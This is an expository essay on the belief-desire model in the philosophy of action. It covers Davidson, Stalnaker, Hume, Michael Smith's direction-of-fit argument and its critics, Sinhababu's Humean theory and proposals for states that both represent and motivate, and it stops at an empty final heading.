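# Belief, Desire and Action: The Standard Model and the Case for Revising It

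## What the belief-desire model says

In the philosophy of action, the belief-desire model explains what a person does by citing a desire for some end and a belief that the action will serve that end. Colin McGinn, in *Belief, Desire, and Action*, uses an example to show why the model needs both. A woman picks up an umbrella on her way out because she wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep people dry. She would not take it if she wanted to stay dry but thought umbrellas useless, or if she knew they worked but wanted to get soaked.

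The model is close to common sense. In *Belief & Desire*, Björn Petersson (2000) was willing to bet that at least half of people with no philosophical training would roughly agree with it, though he admitted generalising from his children, friends and undergraduates. Much of economics and decision theory also relies on the model. The dispute is over how much belief and desire differ. On the standard model, belief represents how things are but cannot move anyone by itself, while desire moves the agent but doesn't represent any fact. On a more recent proposal, the two states have much the same structure.

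### Beliefs, desires and drives

A belief is a state of taking something to be the case, and a desire is a state of wanting it to be the case. Philosophers call both propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, the sort of content that a "that" clause expresses. The woman can have different attitudes to the same proposition, that she will stay dry. She can believe it, doubt it, or want it to be true.

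Some desires depend on others. She wants the umbrella only to stay dry, so her desire for it is instrumental and will vanish if she learns that the umbrella is full of holes. She may want to stay dry only because being wet is uncomfortable. If she wants to avoid discomfort for its own sake, that desire is intrinsic and doesn't depend on a further one.

Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which are written as probabilities between 0 and 1. Decision theory (the mathematical study of choice) combines credences with strengths of desire. Suppose the woman values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk with an umbrella at 8 and a soaking at 0, and that her credence in rain is *c*. Taking the umbrella is worth 8 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 × (1 − *c*), since she gets the 10 only if it doesn't rain. She therefore does better to take it when *c* is above 0.2.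 The theory has rules for how far a darkening sky should raise *c*, but no comparable rule for revising the 10, the 8 and the 0. In its usual form, it takes her basic preferences as given and requires only that they be consistent.

A drive is a bodily state, such as hunger, that prompts behaviour and need not represent any goal. A person can be hungry without having any particular outcome in mind. Wanting soup for lunch is a desire, because it has a content that the world can match or fail to match. The difference matters when interpreting evidence from animals. A hungry rat running to a feeder may want the food there, or hunger may be making it run without any such desire.

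### Davidson: a reason explains an action by causing it

The usual modern statement of the model is Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). Davidson called the pair of states a *primary reason*, which consists of the agent's "pro attitude" toward actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under some description, has that property.

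The phrase "under some description" is there because one action can be described in many ways. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are all descriptions of one action. His wanting the light on explains the action described as flipping the switch, but not as alerting the prowler, because he did not know he was doing that.

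"Pro attitude" covers much more than everyday desire. Davidson included urges, moral views, economic prejudices and passing fancies. He also held that a pro attitude need not be a judgement that the action is worth doing. A man might have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint, and give in to it, without ever thinking it worth doing.

McGinn doubts that every action has this two-part background. Someone who flexes a finger on a whim has no belief about the best means of flexing it. Davidson's account still covers this case, because it requires only a belief that the action is of the wanted kind, and he let perceiving or noticing count as well. McGinn also gives the example of a tongue idly rolling around the mouth, but this falls outside the account, which covers only what people do intentionally. His hardest case is a person raised to think that she wants to be a doctor, who applies to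 medical school because of that belief even though she lacks the desire. A defender can reply that she must have had some pro attitude, perhaps toward following her supposed calling. It is a weakness that this reply is always available, because the more the term "pro attitude" covers, the harder it becomes to describe any action that would count against the model.

Davidson's second condition is that the primary reason must cause the action. He argued for it from the difference between having a reason and acting on it. Suppose a man exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks that exercise will help. He might still exercise only because he likes the company at the gym. His wish to lose weight would then be a reason he has, and it would make sense of what he does, but it would not be why he does it. Davidson proposed that ordinary causation makes the difference between exercising while wanting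 to lose weight and exercising because one wants to lose weight, and he challenged his opponents to name anything else that could.

Many of those opponents held that causes require laws, and that no reliable law connects reasons with actions. Davidson agreed that no such law connects them but denied that this matters. A person who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may describe the events in different terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's paper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, nobody looks for a law that links events by page number. The laws behind human action might likewise be neurological or chemical. Another objection was that a desire is a standing condition and only events can be causes. Davidson answered that the onset of a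 desire is an event, and so is a driver's noticing that his turn is coming up.

The causal view is widely accepted and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, possibly the most widespread theory of intentional action. Davidson argued for it by challenging its opponents to explain in some other way what it means to act "because" of a reason. Carl Ginet later proposed that an intention accompanying the action, which need not cause it, determines which of the agent's reasons was the operative one. If his proposal works, the causal view needs a different argument to support it.

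Davidson also raised a difficulty for his own view. In a 1973 paper, reprinted in the same volume, he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, yet he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. A chain can also be deviant outside the body, as in an example Davidson took from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

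David Armstrong had tried to exclude such cases by requiring that events follow, at least roughly, the course the agent had planned in his reasoning. That may deal with the pigs, but it does not help with the climber, who had formed no plan. Davidson thought that adding an intermediate desire to loosen the hold would not help either, since that desire might also work by unnerving the climber. The states have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. So a desire and a matching belief can cause an action without making it intentional. The climber seems to lack control over his hand. His desire sets off a movement without guiding it, and a full account of desire would have to explain how desires guide movements.

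### Stalnaker: each state defined by way of the other

A primary reason contains a belief and a pro attitude, but Davidson's condition does not define either. Robert Stalnaker, in his book *Inquiry* (1984), defined belief and desire together, as dispositions to act. In paraphrase:

- An agent *desires* that *p* if the agent is disposed to do what would tend to make *p* true, supposing that the agent's beliefs were true.
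- An agent *believes* that *p* if the agent is disposed to do what would tend to satisfy the agent's desires, supposing that *p* and the agent's other beliefs were true.

The suppositions allow for mistakes. If the umbrella is broken and the woman gets drenched, she still wanted to stay dry, because her action would have kept her dry if she had been right about the umbrella.

Each definition mentions the other state, so no single piece of behaviour reveals either one. The woman who reaches for the umbrella may want to stay dry and believe that it works, but her behaviour fits equally well with wanting to get wet and believing that it will funnel water down her neck. To tell which, an observer has to change something, for instance by convincing her that the umbrella is sound and watching whether she puts it back. Animal researchers do much the same when they spoil a food that a rat has learned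 to work for and see whether the rat keeps working.

Stalnaker held that what a belief is about depends partly on what in the world normally causes it, because he did not think that dispositions to act could fix the content of beliefs by themselves. Desire gets its content through its links with belief and action, and it has no tie of its own to the world like the one belief has through evidence.

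One complaint about the definition of desire is that a person can want a mango but not try to get one because the shops are hard to reach. Defining desire as a disposition handles this case, since she would get the mango if it were easier. A second complaint, that the definition counts too much as desire, is harder to answer. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to the collection *The Nature of Desire*, discuss Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to switch on every radio he comes across. He does not enjoy the sound, has no interest in the news and sees nothing good in what he is doing. Quinn's intuition was that the man has no desire, despite his disposition. Anyone who shares this intuition will want the definition to require some favourable view of what is desired. Davidson had a different reason for refusing to define desires by the actions they explain, which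 was that desires also show themselves in feelings and in behaviour that they do not justify.

Lauria and Deonna use such cases to distinguish two conceptions of desire. To desire something is to be moved to bring it about on the motivational conception, and to see it as good in some way on the evaluative conception. They write that most philosophers since Hume have assumed the motivational conception and that few have defended it in detail.

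### Two contrasts that the standard model joins

In the standard model, belief and desire differ in both *representation* and *motivation*. A belief presents something as being so, and it is false if that thing is not so. A desire has a content but does not present that content, or anything else, as a fact. A desire moves the agent, whereas a belief does not do so by itself and only gives direction to a desire that is already there. Hume and, more recently, Michael Smith have argued for this view, known as the Humean theory of motivation.

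These are separate claims, and neither definition above entails that they go together. A state might both represent the world as being a certain way and motivate the person who is in it. Philosophers call such a supposed state a "besire". The meanings of "represent" and "motivate" do not rule out besires, so whether any exist is a matter for argument and evidence. An argument that desires motivate therefore does not by itself show that they represent nothing.

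The two lines are easy to confuse partly because philosophers use one metaphor, a state's *direction of fit*, for both. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* puts it, a belief is supposed to conform to the world, whereas the world is supposed to conform to a desire. If the woman believes it is dry outside but it is raining, her belief is at fault. If she wants it to be dry outside but it is raining, she has made no mistake and need not stop wanting it.

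This metaphor is a helpful picture but explains little. Petersson points out that the "direction" cannot be a direction of causation, because experience affects both beliefs and desires, and both affect what the agent does. He considers an automatic pilot that holds a map, meant to play the part of belief, and a programmed destination, meant to play the part of desire. But the two function alike in the machine, since each makes the rudder respond to satellite signals in a set way. Nothing in the mechanism marks one of them as passive. The metaphor names a difference that its users already feel sure of, and Petersson suspects that much of its appeal comes from a view about which states are open to rational criticism.

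### The proposed revision

The revision, which Peter Railton stated most fully in 2017, treats both belief and desire as compound states. In each, an evaluating part (confidence for belief, favour for desire) regulates a part that guides action. Both states therefore represent, and both help guide what the agent does. When experience differs from what a belief or desire led the agent to expect, that state grows stronger or weaker to reduce the gap.

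Suppose the woman has always wanted to walk in the rain without an umbrella, tries it, finds it miserable, and no longer wants to. A defender of the standard model will say that she wanted the walk as a means to enjoyment and has learned that it is a poor one, while her intrinsic desire for enjoyment has not changed. On the revised account, her desire for the walk itself has weakened in response to what the walk was like. Both descriptions fit the story. Telling them apart would require a case in which a desire changes in response to experience and no change in belief explains why.

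Philosophical argument can settle whether the idea of a state with both roles is coherent, and whether talk of learning what one wants makes sense without it, but not whether people have such states. Given exact rules for revising credences, a formal proof can establish whether the strength of a desire could always equal a credence that the desired thing is good, though the result binds only those who accept both the rules and the equation. Experimenters can alter what an animal or a person expects from an outcome and watch whether behaviour changes too, and brain recordings and clinical cases can reveal whether evaluation and motivation vary independently. Researchers must still decide which of the measured states counts as "desire". A computer model that learns and chooses well shows that the proposed structure can work, but not that human beings have it.

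## The argument that only desire can move us to act

Philosophers who hold that belief cannot produce action without a separate desire usually trace the view to David Hume, but few now rely on his argument for it. Many rely instead on Michael Smith's argument about what it is to have a goal. Neil Sinhababu defends the view as the best explanation of what people do and feel when they deliberate.

### Hume: what reason can discover

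In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume opposed the old view that a good person's reason overcomes her passions. By "reason" he meant the ability to discover truth and falsehood, either by comparing ideas, as in arithmetic, or by learning from experience what causes what. Arithmetic alone doesn't move anyone to act. A merchant totals his accounts because he wants to know what he must pay. Knowledge of causes moves people only if they care about the effects. Someone who learns that a switch starts a fan will leave the switch alone if she doesn't care whether the fan runs. Hume concluded that reason alone never produces an action. He added that it cannot prevent one either, since only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason has none of its own.

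He also argued from the nature of passions, among which he counted desires:

- An idea is true if it agrees with the thing it copies, and false if it disagrees.
- A passion is an "original existence" and copies nothing. A man's anger refers to nothing beyond itself, any more than his height does.
- A passion therefore cannot be true or false.
- Reason can oppose only what is false, so nothing that reason discovers can contradict a passion.

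Hume accepted the consequence that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch a finger does not offend against reason.

Hume's argument about copying supports less than he wanted. If passions copy nothing, no discovery can contradict them, but a discovery might still cause one, just as a loud noise can cause a headache. Hume himself thought that beliefs arouse passions all the time, because the prospect of pleasure or pain makes people want things or dread them. To show that reason alone moves nobody, he has to rely on his observation that facts about causes leave an indifferent person unmoved. An opponent can accept this and still hold that other truths are different. Perhaps nobody can believe that she ought to pull a drowning child from a pond and remain wholly indifferent. When Hume turned to moral judgement in the next book of the *Treatise*, he assumed he had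 already proved that reason alone cannot move us.

Hume's comparison of anger with height also fits badly with the rest of his account. A few sections later he writes of an "object, whose existence we desire", and he explains hope and fear by how probable a good or an evil seems. A desire for an object has a content, unlike a height. Later Humeans accept that desires have content and drop the comparison, while Railton has proposed a different reading of Hume altogether.

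People often seem to act on reason alone, without feeling anything. Hume explained this by distinguishing calm passions from violent ones. He thought that what people call reason here is a passion that causes "no disorder in the temper", which they mistake for a conclusion of the intellect because it is so calm. This explanation is plausible for someone who turns down a second drink because she wants to be fit for work. But if a passion can move a person without her feeling it, a critic cannot refute Hume by describing someone who acted and felt nothing.

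Hume allowed that a desire can be unreasonable when it depends on a false belief. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, uses Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a glass that holds gin mixed with petrol. He should not want to drink what is in the glass, but only because he should not believe that it is gin and tonic. Smith then describes a failing that Hume's account does not cover. A man wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, yet he has no desire to buy it. He is irrational even if all his beliefs and inferences are in order. Smith concludes that some standards for desire do not reduce to standards for belief. These standards need careful wording, since a man who wants money is not irrational for failing to want to kill his wife for the insurance. They also concern only what someone should want given what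 he already wants, so they give no reason to revise an intrinsic desire.

### Smith: having a reason means having a goal

Smith's own argument for the Humean theory does not depend on the claim that passions copy nothing. He gives desires contents, just as he gives them to beliefs, and looks for the difference elsewhere. The argument first appeared in Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, and he developed it in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). It is about *motivating reasons*, the psychological states that explain what a person did, and not about the *normative reasons* that would justify doing it. In outline:

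- Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
- To have a goal is to be in a state whose content the world has to fit.
- Belief is not a state of this kind, because the content of a belief has to fit the world.
- Only desires are states of this kind.
- Anyone who has a motivating reason therefore has a desire.

When the woman from the earlier example takes her umbrella, her goal is to stay dry. If she notices rain on her shoulders, she will keep that goal and tilt the umbrella, whereas she would give up a belief that she was dry. Smith thinks that the state that keeps her adjusting the umbrella therefore cannot be one that ends when she notices evidence against it.

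This conclusion excludes only action without any desire present. Smith's Humean theory still allows a belief to produce a desire by reasoning alone. Christine Korsgaard had argued that if reason requires people with certain beliefs to have certain desires, then those beliefs can be motives. In his reply, Smith imagines a principle by which anyone who believes that another person wants something, and that she could help bring it about, ought to want to help. In a rational person, these beliefs would produce the desire, but Smith denies that they would be her motives. Similarly, someone who believes that *p*, and that *q* follows from *p*, comes to believe that *q*. The earlier beliefs explain the new one, but nobody says that they motivated it.

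Philip Pettit (1987), in *Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, had already complained that Smith neither brought out the central issue between the two sides nor settled it. The complaint has force because the theory is so weak that someone who thinks moral beliefs move people can accept every step of Smith's argument and add that the belief creates the desire it needs. Smith himself combines the two positions in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), where he stands by both Hume's view of motivation and a form of rationalism about morality.

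### From a shopping list to direction of fit

The idea that a state "has to fit" the world, or that the world has to fit the state, comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She described a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man's list has butter on it but he buys margarine. His mistake is in what he did, and he cannot correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the record, and he can correct it by changing the word. The two lists might be identical, so the difference is in how each relates to the shopping.

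J. L. Austin used the phrase "direction of fit" in 1953 for a distinction between fitting a name to a thing and fitting a thing to a name. Anscombe did not use it for her distinction, but Mark Platts, in *Ways of Meaning* (1979), applied it to belief and desire and credited the distinction to her. He wrote that the world "crudely, should be changed" to fit our desires.

Her example does not apply neatly to desire. The man's list expresses an intention, or an order if his wife wrote it, so he makes a mistake if he buys the wrong thing, but an unsatisfied desire need not involve a mistake. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, points out that people readily say that beliefs ought to fit the world but hesitate to say that the world ought to fit desires, since many desires ought to go unsatisfied. An argument based on direction of fit needs something more exact than Platts's "should".

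### Smith's definition by dispositions

Smith replaced it with a claim about what happens to each state when the agent perceives that things are otherwise. In paraphrase:

- A *belief* that *p* tends to disappear when the agent has a perception that not-*p*.
- A *desire* that *p* tends to persist when the agent has a perception that not-*p*, and it disposes the agent to bring it about that *p*.

The definition contains no "ought". As Law explains, Smith planned to use the notion in an account of normative judgement, and the account would have been circular if the notion were itself normative.

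In 2001, David Sobel and David Copp challenged Smith's definition with examples of beliefs that persist when, by that definition, they should disappear. One person still believes in an all-powerful and perfectly good God while aware that such a God is incompatible with the evil in the world. A second is sure his lottery number will come up tonight, though he has never won anything. A third believes it will not snow, despite a forecast of snow he considers reliable. If Smith's definition is right, these people desire what they seem to believe, which is hard to accept. Sobel and Copp also described a desire that behaves like a belief, in which a basketball fan passionately wants his team to win but stops wanting it the moment the team falls behind.

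Law adds the fear of heights, in which a person can feel the solid floor and still believe that he will fall, and the fixed beliefs of patients with delusions. As an example of desires that disappear, he cites Amartya Sen's work on health in India. Women there typically rated their own health as better than men rated theirs, although they were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women were content because they knew they had less access to care. Law thinks they stopped wanting care once they saw that they would not get it. The ratings do not quite show this, because a woman can call her health good and still want a doctor. But if Law is right, the women's desire changed because care was out of reach, not because they had tried it and found it disappointing. The case would therefore count against Smith's definition, but it would not support the idea that desires change through people's experience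 of what they wanted.

Smith can answer many of these examples by pointing to the word "tends". Sugar is soluble even when it fails to dissolve in water that is already full of sugar. In the same way, a delusional belief might be disposed to give way to contrary evidence, even if something in the patient blocks that disposition. And perhaps the fan only ever wanted to be on the winning side, and still does.

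Visual illusions are harder to explain away. In Law's example, a lecturer draws two parallel lines, measures them to check that they are equal, and adds the strokes at the ends that produce the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines now look unequal to him, but he still believes they are equal, and nothing seems to be blocking a tendency to change his mind. "Perception" is ambiguous here. If perceiving that not-*p* includes believing that not-*p*, Smith has defined belief in terms of belief. If it only means that things look that way, the definition is false of anyone who knows that a stick in water isn't really bent. A defender might say that the lecturer would change his mind if he measured again and got a different result. But the defender has to specify which perceptions matter, and the natural answer is those that the believer has no good reason to doubt. That answer relies on the normative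 notion of a good reason, which Smith wanted to avoid.

### Definitions by intention and by reasons

In *Direction of Fit* (1992), Lloyd Humberstone distinguishes belief from desire by what people intend about their own attitudes. On his view, someone who believes that *p* has a background intention not to believe it, given that *p* is false. Someone who desires that *p* intends that *p* come true, given that she desires it.

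The phrase "given that" is essential. The ordinary conditional "if *p* is false, I don't believe it" is logically equivalent to "if I believe *p*, it is true". A person could comply with either one by changing the world to match what she believes, which is the wrong way round for belief. In Humberstone's two intentions, therefore, the believer takes the facts as fixed and adjusts her attitude, while the person with the desire takes her attitude as fixed and adjusts the facts.

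This separates the two directions neatly, but it implies that anyone who has beliefs and desires also has certain intentions. A dog that wants its dinner presumably has no intentions about its own states of mind, and a smoker who is trying to give up may want a cigarette without intending to get one. The definition may also be circular, because an intention is itself a state that the world has to fit. Someone who did not already understand that kind of fit could not learn it from a definition that mentions intentions.

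Nick Zangwill (1998) and Alex Gregory (2012) instead restored the "should". Zangwill distinguished belief and desire by the norms that apply to each. Gregory proposed that a belief is a state we have reason to change in light of the world, whereas a desire is a state that gives us reason to change the world. Stubborn believers are no problem for these accounts, because the man with the lottery ticket has reason to give up his belief even if he never does, and the lecturer has no reason to give up his. As Law remarks, the requirement on belief is then the familiar one that people should believe in proportion to their evidence.

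Desire is a harder case for a normative definition of direction of fit. Warren Quinn's man who switches on every radio he passes seems to have no reason to switch on the next one. On Gregory's account he therefore has no desire to do so, even though his disposition moves him. Quinn would have welcomed this conclusion, but it is awkward for a Humean who thinks that being moved always involves a desire. Gregory later argued that desires are themselves beliefs about reasons, so a philosopher can accept a normative account of direction of fit without accepting the standard model.

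### Whether one definition serves the whole argument

Mary Coleman objected in 2008 that no single conception of direction of fit meets all of Smith's needs. Smith's own wording gives her some support. In 1987 he described what beliefs and desires *tend* to do. A year later, he wrote that a mismatch with the world is "ground for changing" a belief, whereas for a goal it is ground for changing the world. A ground is a reason, so this later wording uses the normative conception.

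Neither definition clearly works at every step of the argument. Smith's definition, in terms of dispositions, suits the step from goals to fit, because people who have a goal tend to keep pursuing it until they reach it. It does not suit belief, as the illusions show. The definition in terms of reasons suits belief better, but it is doubtful that having a goal always gives the agent reason to change the world, since people also pursue pointless and self-destructive goals.

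Avery Archer (2015) defined direction of fit by the role an attitude can play in inference. Roughly, beliefs can serve as premises in classically valid arguments and desires cannot. Since no attitude both can and cannot serve as a premise, this definition guarantees that no attitude has both directions of fit. But it moves the difficulty to an earlier step, because Smith would still have to show that a state through which someone has a goal can never serve as a premise, and nothing in the idea of a goal implies that.

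Kim Frost (2014) doubted that there is a single notion of direction of fit. He argued that an adequate account would identify one relation of fitting, show that it runs in exactly two symmetrical directions, and use it to explain what beliefs and desires are. He found no account that did all three. Some rely on metaphor, and others explain belief and desire by dispositions or reasons, which leaves "fit" with no role in the explanation. Frost also questioned whether the contrast between mind and world applies to desire. A belief represents something other than itself, but what a person wants is often her own future action or state of mind, which is not an outside thing for her mind to match.

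A Humean can accept part of this. If dispositions distinguish belief from desire, she can talk about dispositions instead of fit. She then has to show, without relying on the metaphor of fit, that a state with the dispositions of a belief cannot also have those of a desire.

### The weakest premise

Smith argued that no single state could have both directions of fit. An agent who perceived that not-*p* would have to both lose the state and keep it, so he called the idea "just plain incoherent". His argument works only if the evidence that would remove the state is about the same thing the state moves the agent to bring about. A belief that breaking promises is wrong might be removed by evidence that it is not wrong, and until then might dispose the believer to keep her promises. The same perception would not have to both remove the belief and preserve it. Philosophers who defend such states,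 known as besires, have used this reply.

Law argues that even a state with one content could be subject both to the standards for belief and to the prudential and moral standards for desire. Suppose someone offers you a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage to believe it. You then have reason to drop the belief, because of the evidence, and reason to keep it, because of the money. Because these reasons are of different kinds, you can have both without contradicting yourself.

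Law has shown that Smith cannot rule out states with both roles merely by pointing out that the standards conflict, but his example does not show that any such states exist. You have a reason to keep the belief about the pixies, but you have no reason to put pixies on the wall, and the belief does not make you want to. So you benefit from keeping the belief, but it does not set a goal.

The weakest premise is therefore that only desires, understood as states quite separate from belief, can give someone a goal. If we reject it, we can still accept that people act for reasons only when they have goals and that, as Hume observed, information about causes does not move an indifferent person to act. We can also still call whatever gives someone a goal a "desire". But the argument no longer shows that this state represents nothing as a fact, which the standard model needs in order to separate belief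 from desire so sharply.

### Sinhababu: the Humean theory as a theory about human beings

Direction of fit is not the only possible support for the Humean theory. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, treats the theory as a claim about how human beings happen to work. He thinks that other possible agents might work differently. His version combines two theses:

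- *The desire-belief theory of action*: every action requires a desire, and no mental states are necessary for action beyond a desire and a belief about means.
- *Desire out, desire in*: reasoning can change a desire as its conclusion only if a desire is among its premises.

Sinhababu's second thesis is that reasoning from beliefs alone cannot produce a new desire. Smith allows that it can. Sinhababu thinks that without this thesis, reason would be the master of the passions and not their slave. The thesis covers only reasoning. A person who loses her taste for oysters after food poisoning has not inferred anything, so her change of taste is not a counterexample. Sinhababu's theory therefore allows experience to strengthen or weaken desires, as long as it does not do so through reasoning from beliefs alone.

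Critics of the Humean theory, G. F. Schueler among them, suspect it of trading on two senses of "desire": one as broad as Davidson's "pro attitude", which makes the theory trivially true, and a narrower one, which makes it interesting but perhaps false. Sinhababu responds by listing what desires do:

- *They motivate.* If someone wants an outcome and believes that an action would bring it about, she is motivated to perform that action. Her motivation increases with the strength of the desire and with how likely she thinks success is.
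- *They produce pleasure and displeasure.* Good news about what someone wants pleases her, roughly in proportion to the strength of the desire and to how far the news raises her estimate of the chances. Vividly picturing the outcome pleases her as well. Bad news has the opposite effect.
- *They direct attention.* A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie on the table and not the grain of the wood.
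- *They come in two kinds.* Positive desires, such as wanting a delicious meal, bring delight or disappointment. Aversions, such as wanting not to miss a flight, bring relief or anxiety.
- *They grow stronger with vivid images.* Seeing or imagining what one wants increases the feelings that the desire produces and, to a lesser degree, its power to motivate.

The last item comes from Hume, who illustrated it with a story from ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states. The Athenians let Aristides hear it on their behalf, and he reported that it would be highly advantageous and terribly unjust. They rejected it unanimously. Hume thought they did so because "advantage" was too general an idea to excite anyone, not because they had a great love of justice. Sinhababu adds that the vote might have gone the other way if the citizens had been able to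 picture enemy ships on fire.

A list like this makes the theory easier to test than a definition of desire by motivation alone. Steven Swartzer (2015) discussed two patients with clinical depression who reported strong desires but no motivation to act on them. He took such reports to suggest that people can have a desire without being motivated to act on it. A Humean can answer that the patients had very weak motivation and could not tell, and Swartzer accepted that this was possible. But the theory becomes very hard to refute if its defenders can always explain an action without an apparent desire by a hidden desire, and a desire without apparent motivation by motivation too weak to detect. If desires also direct attention and affect feelings, observers can look for those effects too. Someone who acts to bring about an outcome, but never notices anything connected with it and feels nothing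 when her chances improve or collapse, would be evidence against Sinhababu's theory.

Sinhababu uses the same effects to explain cases that critics raise against the Humean theory. Kant held that acting from duty differs in kind from acting on desire, and W. R. Sorley and J. G. Schurman thought that Humeans could not account for the feeling of obligation. Sinhababu agrees that obligation feels different from other motives, but he does not think that explaining this requires a different kind of motivating state. An aversion to breaking a promise, for instance, would make a person anxious at the thought of breaking it and relieved once she had kept it, and these feelings are quite different from looking forward to dinner.

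He argues that his explanations are better because they are simpler, since they use only desires and beliefs about means. *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) reconstructs this kind of appeal to simplicity, which Humeans had seldom spelled out, and finds several problems with it. Simplicity can be counted in more than one way. A theory with one kind of motivating state that has five sorts of effect is not clearly simpler than a theory with two kinds and fewer claims about each. Simplicity favours the Humean theory only if both theories explain the evidence equally well.

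The strongest challenge to the thesis about reasoning is a case from Stephen Darwall. Roberta, a sheltered student, sees a film about the hardships of textile workers in the American South. It shocks her, and she decides to spend a few hours a week promoting a boycott. Darwall held that her new motive did not derive from any earlier desire. Sinhababu replies that Roberta already wanted people not to suffer, and that the film's vivid images strengthened this desire. He cites her distress as evidence, because on his account a desire causes displeasure when someone vividly sees the opposite of what she wants.

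Roberta's distress supports Sinhababu's argument only if her desire to relieve the workers' suffering came first. Seeing them suffer might instead have distressed her directly, and the distress might then have given her a new desire. Sinhababu could accept this sequence too if it involved no reasoning, but he could not then cite her distress as a sign of an earlier desire. Her behavior before the film does not settle whether she already had the desire, because she had never seen any connection between such suffering and her own life, and so had no occasion to act on a desire to relieve it.

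## Arguments that one state can both represent and motivate

Roberta would not need an earlier desire to relieve suffering if what she learned from the film could itself give her a goal. Some philosophers think beliefs can do this. Others hold that desires are a kind of belief, or that desires resemble perceptions. Ruth Millikan has described animal signals that both carry information and direct behaviour.

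### Beliefs that motivate

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel distinguished unmotivated desires, such as thirst, which simply come over a person, from motivated desires, which a person arrives at by considering reasons. Suppose a woman has no interest in Italian now but enrols in a class because she knows she will want to speak it in Rome next summer. A Humean will say that she must already want her future self to get by. Nagel could agree that she has this desire, since anyone who pursues a goal for a reason counts as wanting it. But he thought that we may ascribe the desire to her only because the reason has moved her, in which case the desire need not be part of what moved her.

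This leaves open whether the desire or the pursuit came first. We may be entitled to ascribe a desire to everyone who pursues a goal, and a desire may also cause the pursuit every time. The woman probably worries about being lost for words in Rome and feels relieved once she has enrolled. Sinhababu counts such feelings as signs of a desire that was already motivating her.

John McDowell applied a similar idea to virtue in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978). If a kind woman at a party sees a shy guest standing alone and goes over to talk to him, McDowell held that the way she sees the situation can explain what she does without any further desire. A Humean will object that someone else could see the situation in exactly the same way and stay where he is. McDowell denied this, arguing that the other person may know that the guest is shy but doesn't appreciate what that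 means as she does. If he did, he would be moved too.

It is hard to find out what someone appreciates without looking at what she does. If every failure to act counts as a failure to see, no case could be evidence against McDowell's view. One could instead test whether a person notices small signs of discomfort or can predict what would put the guest at ease. But a confidence trickster might do better than the kind woman on all such tests, and use what he saw to pick his victim. McDowell would have to say that the trickster misses something, but it is hard to say what, except that he isn't moved to help.

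J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" in the 1980s, and philosophers have often suggested moral convictions as examples. Smith's charge of incoherence fails against these convictions because the facts that would refute one are not the facts it moves the person to change. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, thinks this leaves Smith with an argument from simplicity, that we should not add besires to our psychology if they explain nothing more than beliefs and desires do.

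Smith also argued that a person can lose one half of a supposed besire and keep the other. In *The Moral Problem*, he drew on Michael Stocker's observation that depression and exhaustion can take away people's will to do what they still think good. Suppose a woman has visited an elderly neighbour every week because she thinks it right. She becomes depressed and no longer has any inclination to go, though she believes as firmly as before that she should. If her conviction had been a single state that both represented and motivated, she could not have lost the motivation and kept the belief. Smith would conclude that she had a belief and a separate desire, and lost only the desire.

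McDowell can reply that the depressed woman no longer sees her neighbour's situation quite as she did. That may be true of some depressed people, but it need not be true of all. A better reply is that a state can have a power without exercising it. Gregory (2017), in *Might Desires Be Beliefs about Normative Reasons for Action?*, compares the power of desires to motivate with the power of beer to inebriate, which beer has even when nobody gets drunk on it. Depression may likewise stop the woman's belief from motivating her without removing a separate desire. A Humean cannot easily dismiss this, because Swartzer's two patients reported strong desires but no motivation. If depression can block a desire without destroying it, it can presumably block a motivating belief too. Smith would have better evidence if the woman lost all inclination to do what she thought right but stayed as keen as ever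 on food, work and company, because a missing desire could explain that selective loss and a general blockage could not.

*A State of Besire* (2021) offers an example from outside morality. A novelist has sold 20 copies of a self-published book and hopes to win the Nobel Prize. His hope is groundless, as a belief might be, and will normally vanish when the committee names someone else. Until then, like a desire, it may survive strong evidence that he will lose. The paper counts a state as belief-like if it tends to disappear in the face of contrary evidence, and as desire-like if it tends to persist. Hope meets both conditions because it gives way to conclusive evidence but not to inconclusive evidence.

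These definitions are too broad. An employee who believes he will get a pay rise may keep believing it despite an office rumour to the contrary, but stop when his boss says no. Under these definitions, his ordinary belief would also be a besire.

The paper's other argument is that hope involves more than a belief and a desire. Vera and Alex each receive a lottery ticket. Both want to win and think it unlikely, but only Alex hopes to. He keeps imagining what he would buy and looks forward to the draw. Vera doesn't hope, because the odds are so poor that she would only be disappointed. A Humean can describe this difference without a third kind of state. Alex dwells on the prize, and vivid images strengthen the feelings that a desire produces.

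### Desires as beliefs about reasons

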